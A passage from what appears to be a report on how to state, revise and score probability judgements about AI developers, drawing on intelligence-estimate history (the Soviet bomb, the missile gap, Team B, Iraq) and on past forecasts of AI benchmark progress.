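Rounding loses the most accuracy at the ends of the probability scale, at least for good forecasters. That matters for AI because the worst outcomes are often the ones that analysts consider improbable. A 4 percent chance of a catastrophe is four times as bad, on average, as a 1 percent chance, yet both are "remote". But when Friedman and colleagues rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme forecasts into seven equal steps, the median score improved slightly, presumably because some of those forecasters had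 been overconfident.

The forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average, and all of them were about future events. Nobody has shown that people can make equally fine distinctions about AI in 2030, or about what a company already has on its servers.

### The case against numbers

The main objection to numbers is false precision. PHIA explains that British analysts use words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent might look more exact than it is. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

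Some practitioners think even seven steps are too many. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief article by a former analyst, proposes four. He has written and edited thousands of assessments and says only a tiny percentage used the official framework. He complains that it asks analysts to judge within five percentage points, which is overstated, since only two of its seven steps are that narrow. But his account of what analysts do in practice is worth taking seriously, because a scale they ignore can't inform anyone.

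The tournament results partly answer Lowenthal. Making forecasts less precise consistently worsened their scores, which would not have happened if the difference between 60 and 70 percent were only a matter of mood. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, accepted in an email published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real". But she replied that using too few categories discards information, especially from the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

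Numbers could still mislead the people who use them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Contrary to critics' fears, professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and keener to gather more information. But when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers worsened overconfidence, especially among the poorer forecasters. This suggests training analysts and checking their track records before relying on their figures.

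An assessor can also give numbers without implying more precision than her evidence supports. If the 43 percent came from a guessed likelihood ratio, she can publish "about 45 percent" and lose almost nothing. The tournament's forecasters rounded without being asked to, and about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

### Why confidence is a separate statement

Analytic confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a probability. An assessor can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. She might also give a 50 percent chance that a developer is holding back a much stronger model, but with low confidence, because an honest account from one of its engineers could move her estimate to 90 percent or 10 percent.

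The difference shows an official how useful more information would be. Further study of the coin is a waste of money, but if the assessment of the developer has low confidence, asking for interviews with its staff may be a better first step than acting on the estimate.

PHIA rates confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. AI developers are a complex and volatile subject, so many judgements about them will not rate "high", however good the sources. American practice is less consistent. An ODNI directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. But according to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, the directive had never defined the levels, agencies used different criteria, and most products seemed to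 default to "moderate".

In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. The CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence. As Friedman and colleagues point out, the key judgements used none of the probability words defined in the report's glossary. Readers could not tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable or only thought the sources were weaker.

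Probability and confidence are not fully independent, however. The paper from the National Intelligence University gives the example "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment" and calls it nonsensical. A little arithmetic shows why. An analyst's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to end up at each. If she is at 97 percent, the chance that new evidence will bring her down to 50 percent can be at most 6 percent, since

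0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 100% = 97%

If an analyst thinks a single report could easily lower her probability estimate from 97 percent to 50 percent, her real estimate is below 97 percent. Low confidence is appropriate for probabilities that still have room to move a long way.

### Three sentences from 2026

In June 2026, cyber and intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about AI and hacking. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*). The sentence works well as a warning because it is short and clearly urgent. The agencies mostly wanted organisations to patch their software faster and control access better, which is sensible advice even if the danger arrives later than they predicted.

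It works much less well as an estimate. "Months" could mean two or 20. The statement gives no probability for its central claim and doesn't clearly define the event. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the agencies expected hacking skills like those of the best restricted models to become broadly available "within the year", which might mean by December 2026 or by June 2027. CyberScoop also noted that older and open models could already exploit weaknesses, so on a loose definition the event had happened before the agencies warned of it. The statement would not help a ministry choose between replacing its old computers in six months and in 18, and nobody could later score its accuracy.

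On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Strictly, that excludes only a probability of zero. The phrase makes sense as a cautious decision rule in a safety framework, where a company may want to apply strict controls until it has shown that they are unnecessary. But outsiders learn almost nothing from it about how likely the event is. The wording would have been the same if OpenAI's own estimate had risen from 5 percent to 60 percent during the following weeks. An observer who had read "cannot rule out" as a formality would have been badly surprised when the company declared Astra Critical on September 1.

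In July, CAISI used a plainer word, "probably", when it judged that no open-weight model available at GLM-5.2's release was more capable than GLM-5.2. On the intelligence agencies' scale, "probably" means 55 to 80 percent, but the directive that sets the scale doesn't cover CAISI, which is part of a standards institute. CAISI also used "probably" for its claims about the model's cyber skills and resistance to hijacking, though the three claims rested on different evidence.

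Here a number would have been easy to produce. If two models score a and b on a test, with standard errors s_a and s_b, the chance that the first is really better on that kind of task is roughly

P = Φ((a − b)/√(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that the tester had no view beforehand. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 ± 2.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73.6 ± 2.8, which gives about 69 percent. On PortBench the scores were 41.7 ± 4.5 and 43.8 ± 5.4, which gives only 38 percent. CAISI could do the same with its overall capability scores and print the answer after the word "probably". The figure would still need some judgement, because CAISI can't have tested every open model in the world.

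### A model key judgement

British standards require a judgement to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that events can show it to be wrong (PHIA (2025) calls this being "falsifiable"). The Five Eyes sentence can be rewritten to meet that standard, with a number and a confidence level added. The version below is one that analysts could have defended at the end of July 2026, after UK AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3:

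> We judge it likely (about 75 percent) that by July 31, 2027, anyone will be able to download a model that achieves arbitrary code execution on at least 20 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, in a test by UK AISI or CAISI. Our confidence is moderate because two government institutes have tested current models directly, but on only one benchmark, and Chinese developers may stop publishing their weights. If a downloadable model succeeds on five of the flaws by the end of January 2027, we will raise the probability to about 90 percent. If none does, we will lower it to about 50 percent. We will also review it immediately if the leading Chinese developers stop publishing their strongest models.

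The leading American models were at the target of 20 flaws in July. Open models lag them in cyber by an estimated four to seven months, so one might be expected to reach the target well before the deadline. But K3's count was zero, so a probability of 75 percent seems high enough, though someone else might say 60.

The analysts can also check their present figure by writing down how they would revise it. They published 75 percent, and would change it to 90 if a model passes the January mark and to 50 if none does. If they see a 60 percent chance of a pass, the later figures average 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50, or 74 percent, which is close to 75. If the average were 60 percent, at least one of the numbers would be wrong.

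The rewritten judgement is narrower than the original. The Five Eyes agencies were worried about attacks on hospitals and power companies, while the rewritten judgement is about a browser engine. Developers might also train on the 41 flaws, which would make a pass weaker evidence. An assessor has to accept some narrowness to get a judgement she can score, but she should explain why she thinks the test represents the wider danger.

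### When to revise

Later in 1951, the American agencies updated their estimate on Yugoslavia. They wrote that new military preparations gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion that an attack was a serious possibility. Readers could not tell whether the odds had gone up, because the agencies had not stated any odds in the earlier estimate.

Revising on fixed dates is the simplest system, and officials like it because they know when to expect the paper. The faster the subject changes, the closer together the dates need to be. If a quantity doubles every d months, after m months it has grown by a factor of 2^(m/d). The table applies this formula to the length of task that AI models can complete, using doubling times of about three months (METR's January 2026 table), four months (later estimates) and seven months (the older trend).

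| Age of the figure | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times too low | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |

At the four-month doubling rate, a yearly report is out by a factor of eight when the next one appears. If clearing the text for publication took two months, it is out by a factor of about eleven.

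The authors can easily reduce this error by publishing the growth rate with the figure, for example "four hours in March 2026, doubling about every four months", so that readers can extrapolate. If the doubling time turns out to be three months, a reader who extrapolates to March 2027 will get a figure that is too low by a factor of two, while the original figure would be too low by a factor of 16. The extrapolated figure could also be too high if progress stalls, so new editions are still needed.

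Revising a judgement only on fixed dates works badly when events are sudden. If a yearly paper had come out in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, readers would have waited until the following summer for an edition that covered it. Naming events in advance that will trigger a revision fills that gap. Examples are a new version of a company's safety policy and the release of an open model that beats every earlier one. However, somebody has to notice the event, and slow changes may never trigger a revision. Growth in the use of AI for research could be missed this way, because it need not look dramatic in any single month.

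Assessors of AI developers could sensibly review every key judgement each quarter, and sooner if a trigger event occurs. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly reviews, which is smaller than many of the other errors in the assessment.

### What changed, the world or the measure?

American and British analysts both have to tell readers how a judgement differs from the last one. ODNI wants analysts to explain whether new information or different reasoning led to the change, and to avoid boilerplate. It also lets them leave this out of recurring products when nothing has changed. That seems a mistake for a standing assessment, since readers can't tell a judgement checked last week from one nobody has looked at since spring. Analysts could show the difference by adding one line with the date of last review.

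A log of changes needs one more column than most have, for the kind of change. Three entries from 2026 show why:

| Date | Subject | Old | New | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Time horizons of recent models | METR's January values | Up to 20% lower | The measure: METR corrected its method |
| July | Lag of the best Chinese model CAISI had tested | About 8 months | About 6 months | Both: a new model and a different set of tests |
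| August | Chance that OpenAI would halt for six months while a rival carried on | 10% | About 14% | The evidence: a two-week pause |

The figures fell because METR changed its arithmetic, but an official who saw only the old and new figures might conclude in March that AI had become less capable. At a doubling time of four months, a 20 percent cut equals about five or six weeks of progress, which is enough to look like a slowdown.

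Assessors can separate the two kinds of change by scoring an old model on the new measure. Suppose a model had a time horizon of 10 hours, a correction reduces that to 8, and its successor then scores 12. The published figures rise from 10 to 12, or 20 percent, but the change in the technology is the rise from 8 to 12 on the corrected measure, or 50 percent. The published headline figures aren't enough to split CAISI's July entry this way, so it should stay marked as "both" until someone runs the older models on the full new suite.

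The probability in a forecast with a deadline can change as time passes, even without news. Say an assessor gives a 20 percent chance that an event will happen within 12 months and thinks it equally likely at any time. If six months pass without it, the chance that it will happen before the deadline is only about 11 percent. She should lower the figure a little each month and log the reason as the passage of time. Even if her first figure was right, she will usually make six small cuts in a row, though a reader may take them as a sign that she was too alarmed at the start.

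Public forecasters of AI have to state their uncertainty and revise their judgements in the open. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that it published in April 2025. By the end of that year its forecasters had moved their own dates later, and in the spring of 2026 they moved them earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, which means growth of between a little over sixfold and eightfold in a year. Critics have mocked the group for changing its mind. That is unfair to people who publish dated revisions, but large moves in both directions within a year do suggest that the earlier dates deserved low confidence. Because METR's results feed into the forecasts, a correction by METR can move a predicted date even when no laboratory has done anything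 new.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a crowd forecasting site, show the same thing. At the beginning of 2022, the median forecast for "weakly general AI", a system that can pass a particular set of tests, was in the 2040s. It fell by more than a decade that spring, after a run of impressive models. In late July 2026 it was August 2028, and the median for a more demanding question on general AI was October 2032. The site updates continuously, but it can't fill in the last column of the log. About 1,800 people had forecast on the first question by July, and the median can move because forecasters learned something, because different people joined, or because another month passed.

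### How far to move

The best evidence on whether frequent revision means overreacting to headlines comes from the same IARPA tournament. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 forecasters on 481 questions and found that the most accurate ones revised often and in small steps. The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, by then working in teams, made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points.

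The differences in accuracy were moderate. An average untrained forecaster had a predicted Brier score of 0.36 (on the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2). Someone who revised much more often than average, or in much smaller steps, had a predicted score of 0.33. The researchers measured habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so the link isn't just due to easy questions producing both the habits and the accuracy.

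Forecasters who revised in small steps did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction, so their success is not a reason for an assessor to shrink her revisions. Those who revised frequently started out no more accurate than anyone else but improved over time. The researchers also recalculated everyone's scores with larger and smaller revisions. Making each revision 20 to 30 percent larger would have improved accuracy by about 0.3 percent, so on average people were not overreacting to the news.

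A randomised comparison offers some evidence that training improves forecasting. The organisers chose about half the participants at random for an hour's instruction in base rates, combining sources and updating. As the researchers explained in Scientific American, the trained group went on to make smaller and more frequent revisions, and their accuracy improved by about 8 to 10 percent.

The finding that good forecasters revise in small steps comes from questions that mostly concerned elections, wars and economies, half of which lasted 81 days or less. Judgements about AI developers often run for longer and may change more abruptly. When a company discloses that it has automated most of its research, a large revision is right, and an assessor who moved only from 15 to 20 percent because of this finding would be misusing it. The advice to start from a base rate, review the judgement often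 and match the size of each revision to the strength of the evidence transfers better.

In the tournament, people who often re-entered their existing forecast were slightly less accurate than others, which complicates the advice to log every review. The effect disappeared among superforecasters, and Atanasov and colleagues can't tell whether the people who re-entered forecasts had looked at the evidence first. At a quarterly review, "no change" is the quickest thing to write, so an assessor may be tempted to enter it without much thought. An assessor can make this less likely by also recording the strongest new evidence against the judgement and explaining why it wasn't enough to change it.

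The working log can record every two-point change, but officials don't need to hear about each one. The published assessment changes when a figure crosses a threshold at which somebody would act, or when it has drifted ten points from the last edition. Without the second rule, five small revisions in the same direction could move a judgement from 45 percent to 60 without anyone outside the team noticing.

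## How intelligence estimates of rival technology have turned out

With a log of dated probabilities, an official can check how good the assessors' judgement has been. The Brier score serves for this. With f for each probability and o for each outcome (1 or 0), the formula is:

B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Suppose an assessor gave three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first happened. Her squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. That is better than the 0.25 she would have scored by always saying 50 percent. But the 0.7 forecast accounts for nine-tenths of her total error, so three forecasts are far too few to judge her by.

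The score also rewards honesty. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90 percent.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If four of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 40 percent for all ten is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better), but his forecasts don't show which four to expect. Another forecaster says 70 percent for the four that happen and 30 percent for the six that don't. She is poorly calibrated, because her "70 percent" events always happen, but she scores 0.09 and her forecasts are much more useful.

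Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, split the Brier score into three parts to show this:

B = variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance depends only on how often the events happen, and is 0.24 for both forecasters here. The first forecaster has no discrimination and no calibration error, while the second has the maximum discrimination, 0.24, and a calibration error of 0.09. Her fault is easier to fix, because a reader who knows her record can treat her 70 percent as close to certainty, but no reader can get information from the first forecaster's figures that he didn't have.

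### Judgements that are hard to score

Some judgements are too vague to score, such as a statement that a company "could" release a dangerous model. Leaving them out makes the record look better than it is, because analysts can use vague language on the hardest questions. The assessors should publish the share of judgements they could not score, along with a second Brier score that treats each vague forecast as 50 percent.

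Other judgements change the outcome they predict. If an assessor gives an 80 percent chance that a company will release an unsafe model, and officials then persuade it to wait, her forecast scores a poor 0.64 although she may have been right. She can avoid this by writing two forecasts, one that assumes the government does nothing and one that allows for its likely response. If the government acts, she voids the first and scores the second. She has to say in advance which actions would void a forecast, or she could excuse every false alarm by claiming that her warning worked.

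### The Canadian record

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities in internal versions of their reports, but left these numbers out of the finished versions. For example, they judged it very unlikely (10 percent) that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division assessed the outcomes, and agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

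The average Brier score was 0.074, which is the variance of the outcomes (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). Discrimination was therefore 76 percent of its maximum, compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock. The two groups answered different questions, so the Canadians may have had an easier task. Still, 94 percent of their forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

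The researchers checked whether the forecasts they had left out would have undermined the result. About 16 percent of the forecasts had no number because their wording was too vague, and about 20 percent of the numbered ones had an unclear outcome. Counting the vague forecasts as 50 percent raised the Brier score to 0.097, and giving the unclear outcomes partial marks raised it to 0.090, both of which are still good scores.

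The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Likely events happened more often than they said, and unlikely events less often, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes think this comes from a professional habit of caution, since analysts have to defend their work to sceptical managers and officials. Changing each 75 percent forecast to 90 percent and each 25 percent forecast to 10 percent, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale, reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they fitted this correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones. The correction also changed 90 percent to 100 percent, which would be reckless in a warning about a catastrophe.

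This record may not apply to a fast-moving technology. Most of the forecasts concerned political events within about a year, a period over which a government can often be safely predicted to continue as before. A forecast that AI capabilities will not change would soon be badly wrong. A much larger share of AI forecasts would also have unclear outcomes, because analysts may never learn what a company had on its servers, whereas they usually learn whether a war has started.

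An average over 1,514 forecasts is also a poor guide to the few that matter most. The four American estimates below were that important. They are famous mainly because they were wrong, so they show how analysts make mistakes but not how often.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, soon to be part of the CIA, judged that the Soviet Union would probably produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that further study made the forecast worse. In July 1948 the CIA told the president that the most probable date was mid-1953 and that a bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 at the earliest (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). Analysts repeated both dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If "remotely possible" meant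 a 5 percent chance by mid-1950, the implied forecast for August 1949 has a Brier score above 0.9.

Western analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little rich uranium ore in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain had also taken control of the best sources elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts did not know that the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals.

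The analysts did have a strong clue. An engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced only three to five tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and 30 tons could produce up to 60 tons of metal. Shipping papers and wartime photographs of the plant supported the engineer's account. The analysts saw that the figures pointed to two large reactors, but decided that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore to supply them. They should have doubted the ore estimate, which rested on old surveys, rather than the calcium figures.

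The analysts also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The first American test came 31 months after that reactor started, so the analysts counted 31 months from June 1947 and called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946, 32 months before the first Soviet test. The American timetable was almost exactly right, but the analysts had the wrong starting date. They also assumed the Soviets could not move faster than the Americans had, although Soviet scientists had advantages the Americans had lacked, including stolen designs and the knowledge that a bomb would work.

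The United States at least learned of the Soviet bomb quickly. Some officials had pressed for a way to detect a test, and a provisional monitoring network was running by the spring of 1949, according to the National Security Archive. Those officials had prepared for an early bomb even though the official estimate called it unlikely.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. American agencies began to fear a "missile gap". In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to have organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim that June.

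The main estimate of the period was the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the agencies approved in February 1960. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare its forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the number that later analysis established:

| Middle of | Actual number | Air Force's forecast | Agencies' forecast |
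|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. It was based on what Soviet factories could produce, assuming one missile plant for the low figure and two for the high one. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so the agencies assumed they would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was cumbersome, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

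The agencies had already noticed that the programme was slower than they had feared. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, explaining that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. That principle was sound, but it didn't make the forecast accurate, because nobody in Washington knew what the Soviets intended.

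By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force argued that the agencies were failing to find the others. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a programme to produce 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, which should have left far more traces.

A rough calculation supports Inlow. If launchers stood in groups of eight, 160 of them would need 20 sites. If American spy planes had photographed only a quarter of the likely areas, they would have had a 75 percent chance of missing any one site, but only about a 0.3 percent chance (0.75^20) of missing all 20. Even if analysts overlooked half the sites in their photographs, the chance of missing all 20 would be only about 7 percent. The calculation assumes that the Soviets had not deliberately put the sites where the planes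 didn't fly, an assumption the Air Force could have disputed.

Better evidence settled the argument over Soviet missile numbers. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that Soviet claims of a large missile force were a bluff. That September the agencies issued *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which cut the estimate of current strength to 10 to 25 launchers. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented and forecast about 250.

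The Air Force wanted more missiles of its own, and a large Soviet force would have justified them. But the Army and Navy, whose estimates came closest to the truth in June 1961, competed with the Air Force for money and so had a reason to prefer low numbers. Their greater accuracy doesn't show that they were less self-interested.

### Team B, 1976

After the missile gap, American forecasts erred in the other direction. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter showed that officials in the 1960s had mostly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. A board of presidential advisers thought the intelligence agencies were still underestimating and pressed for a rival assessment. The CIA's director, George Bush, agreed, and in 1976 three groups of outsiders, together called Team B, examined the agencies' evidence.

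Two of the groups studied technical questions. The third, under the historian Richard Pipes, had at most 12 weeks to study Soviet aims. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says openly that the team's members were known to take "a more somber view" of the threat than the agencies did. It accuses the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and concludes that Moscow was preparing to fight and win such a war.

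That conclusion had no date or probability, so nobody can score it, but the report's forecast for the Backfire bomber is specific enough to check. Team B expected perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984. Anne Cahn, in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993), put the actual number that year at 235. Team B also thought the Soviets might use the bomber to attack the United States, because it could refuel in the air. It acknowledged that they had few tankers, had done little refuelling practice and flew mostly short missions, which suggested that they meant the Backfire for targets in Europe and China.

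Cahn also writes that Team B found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that they might already have done so. The same reasoning would support belief in any weapon that nobody has seen.

According to an encyclopedia article, *Team B*, the scholar Raymond Garthoff later wrote that virtually all of Team B's criticisms "proved to be wrong". His judgment may be too sweeping. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the two technical groups had made a constructive contribution, though it did not judge whose estimates were right. It also said that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome of the group on Soviet aims.

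Team B was also right that Soviet leaders did not necessarily think like Americans, but it may have misread the reason for the arms build-up. According to History News Network, a later study sponsored by the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall found that the defence industry, not the high command, had played a key role in it. Analysts who inferred a plan for war from the number of weapons therefore exaggerated Soviet aggression.

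### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It said flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade "if left unchecked". The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American inspectors found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. They concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

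After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further advanced than the agencies had believed, and analysts didn't want to underestimate Iraq again. After the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had little new evidence. Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. He had made up his story, and the CIA could not question him until 2004. The agencies also thought that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, although the Energy Department's specialists correctly believed that the tubes were for rockets.

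Iraq had hidden weapons in the past, so analysts tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of skilful hiding. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles in about 700 inspections, the agencies did not revise the estimate. Robert Jervis argued in 2006 that better analysis would still have judged that Iraq probably had such weapons, but with much less certainty. Less certainty would have made the error smaller, since a flat assertion that turns out false has a Brier score close to 1, while a forecast of 65 percent would have scored 0.42.

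The invasion also made part of the estimate impossible to score, because nobody can now observe whether Iraq would have built a nuclear weapon by 2010 if left alone. The inspectors' findings make that look unlikely. The invasion could not change whether the claim about existing stockpiles was true, because that claim described what Iraq had when the estimate was written.

### The same mistakes with AI developers

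Analysts during the missile gap and on Team B inferred what the Soviets would build from what they could build. An assessor can make the same mistake about an AI company by assuming that it will use its new chips to train the largest possible model. GPT-5 apparently used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, although OpenAI had the chips for more. Capacity is still a better guide to what a company will do than it was for the Soviet Union, because a company loses money when expensive chips sit idle. An assessor can use it to estimate roughly how much computing the company will do, but not what the computing will be for.

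The difference between what a developer could do and what it would do also matters less once a model is finished. A decision to deploy more Soviet missiles took more than a year to carry out because crews had to build launch sites, whereas a company can release a trained model in a day. Officials should therefore prepare for what an existing model can do, even if its owner has no plan to release it.

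Overcorrection can affect any assessment. The clearest cases are Iraq and Team B, where people were reacting to earlier underestimates. DeepSeek's R1 could cause overcorrection in estimates of Chinese developers, since an analyst whom it surprised in January 2025 has a personal reason to rate the next Chinese model too highly. General warnings to be more careful may not help. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that telling all analysts to beware of overconfidence may just make them underconfident, as the Canadians already were. An assessor should instead record whether each past estimate of the lag was too high or too low, and adjust only if most of the errors were in the same direction.

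A search that finds no evidence of a capability should make an analyst think it less likely to exist, if only slightly, so it is a mistake to treat the missing evidence as a sign of concealment. She is right to suspect that an AI company has a hidden model, because developers usually have something newer in-house. But the company's silence doesn't strengthen that suspicion or give her reason to think the hidden model is far stronger than the released one.

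Inlow's argument from missing traces applies only partly to AI. A large secret data centre would need builders, chips and electricity, so failing to find one is evidence that it does not exist. But a company can train a secret model in a known data centre.

The misjudgement of Soviet uranium closely resembles American thinking about Chinese chips. In both cases analysts knew that a rival was short of something important and that its supplies had been restricted, but they gave too little weight to the ways it might manage with less. AI analysts can test a released model within days and discover their mistake, whereas the analysts of the Soviet programme had no such test until the bomb went off in 1949. Today's assessors are in much the same position with models that companies keep to themselves.

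## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI progress since at least 2021, and enof of the deadlines have passed to judge their accuracy. The earliest forecasts mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, while later ones have erred in both directions.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the prediction site Hypermind of the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, and 52 percent by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much. Just before the first deadline, Google published a model that scored 50.3 percent, almost three years ahead of the forecast.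 Steinhardt reviewed the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. They expected a score of 57.1 percent, and the best model reached 67.5 percent. They overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to deliberate tampering, expecting 70.4 percent when the actual result was 66.6 percent.

Forecasters may have underestimated progress on MATH partly because they thought in percentage points. In CAISI's logistic model, a score near zero climbs slowly at first and then very fast, even if capability grows steadily. The forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer to double, from 0.07 to 0.15, but the odds rose about fourteenfold. Over the next year, the odds only slightly more than doubled, bringing the best score to about 70 percent by June 2023. A forecaster who overcorrected by extrapolating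 the first year's growth in the odds would have predicted 93 percent.

The forecast of 12.7 percent would also have looked much better if Google had published its paper a week later, although the model would have been just as good. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt writes that the first year's results were in the far right tail of what forecasters had predicted, and admits that he and other experts had underestimated progress too.

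The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a larger contest between June and October 2022. It recruited 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Four of those were about AI benchmarks or contests. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

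| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

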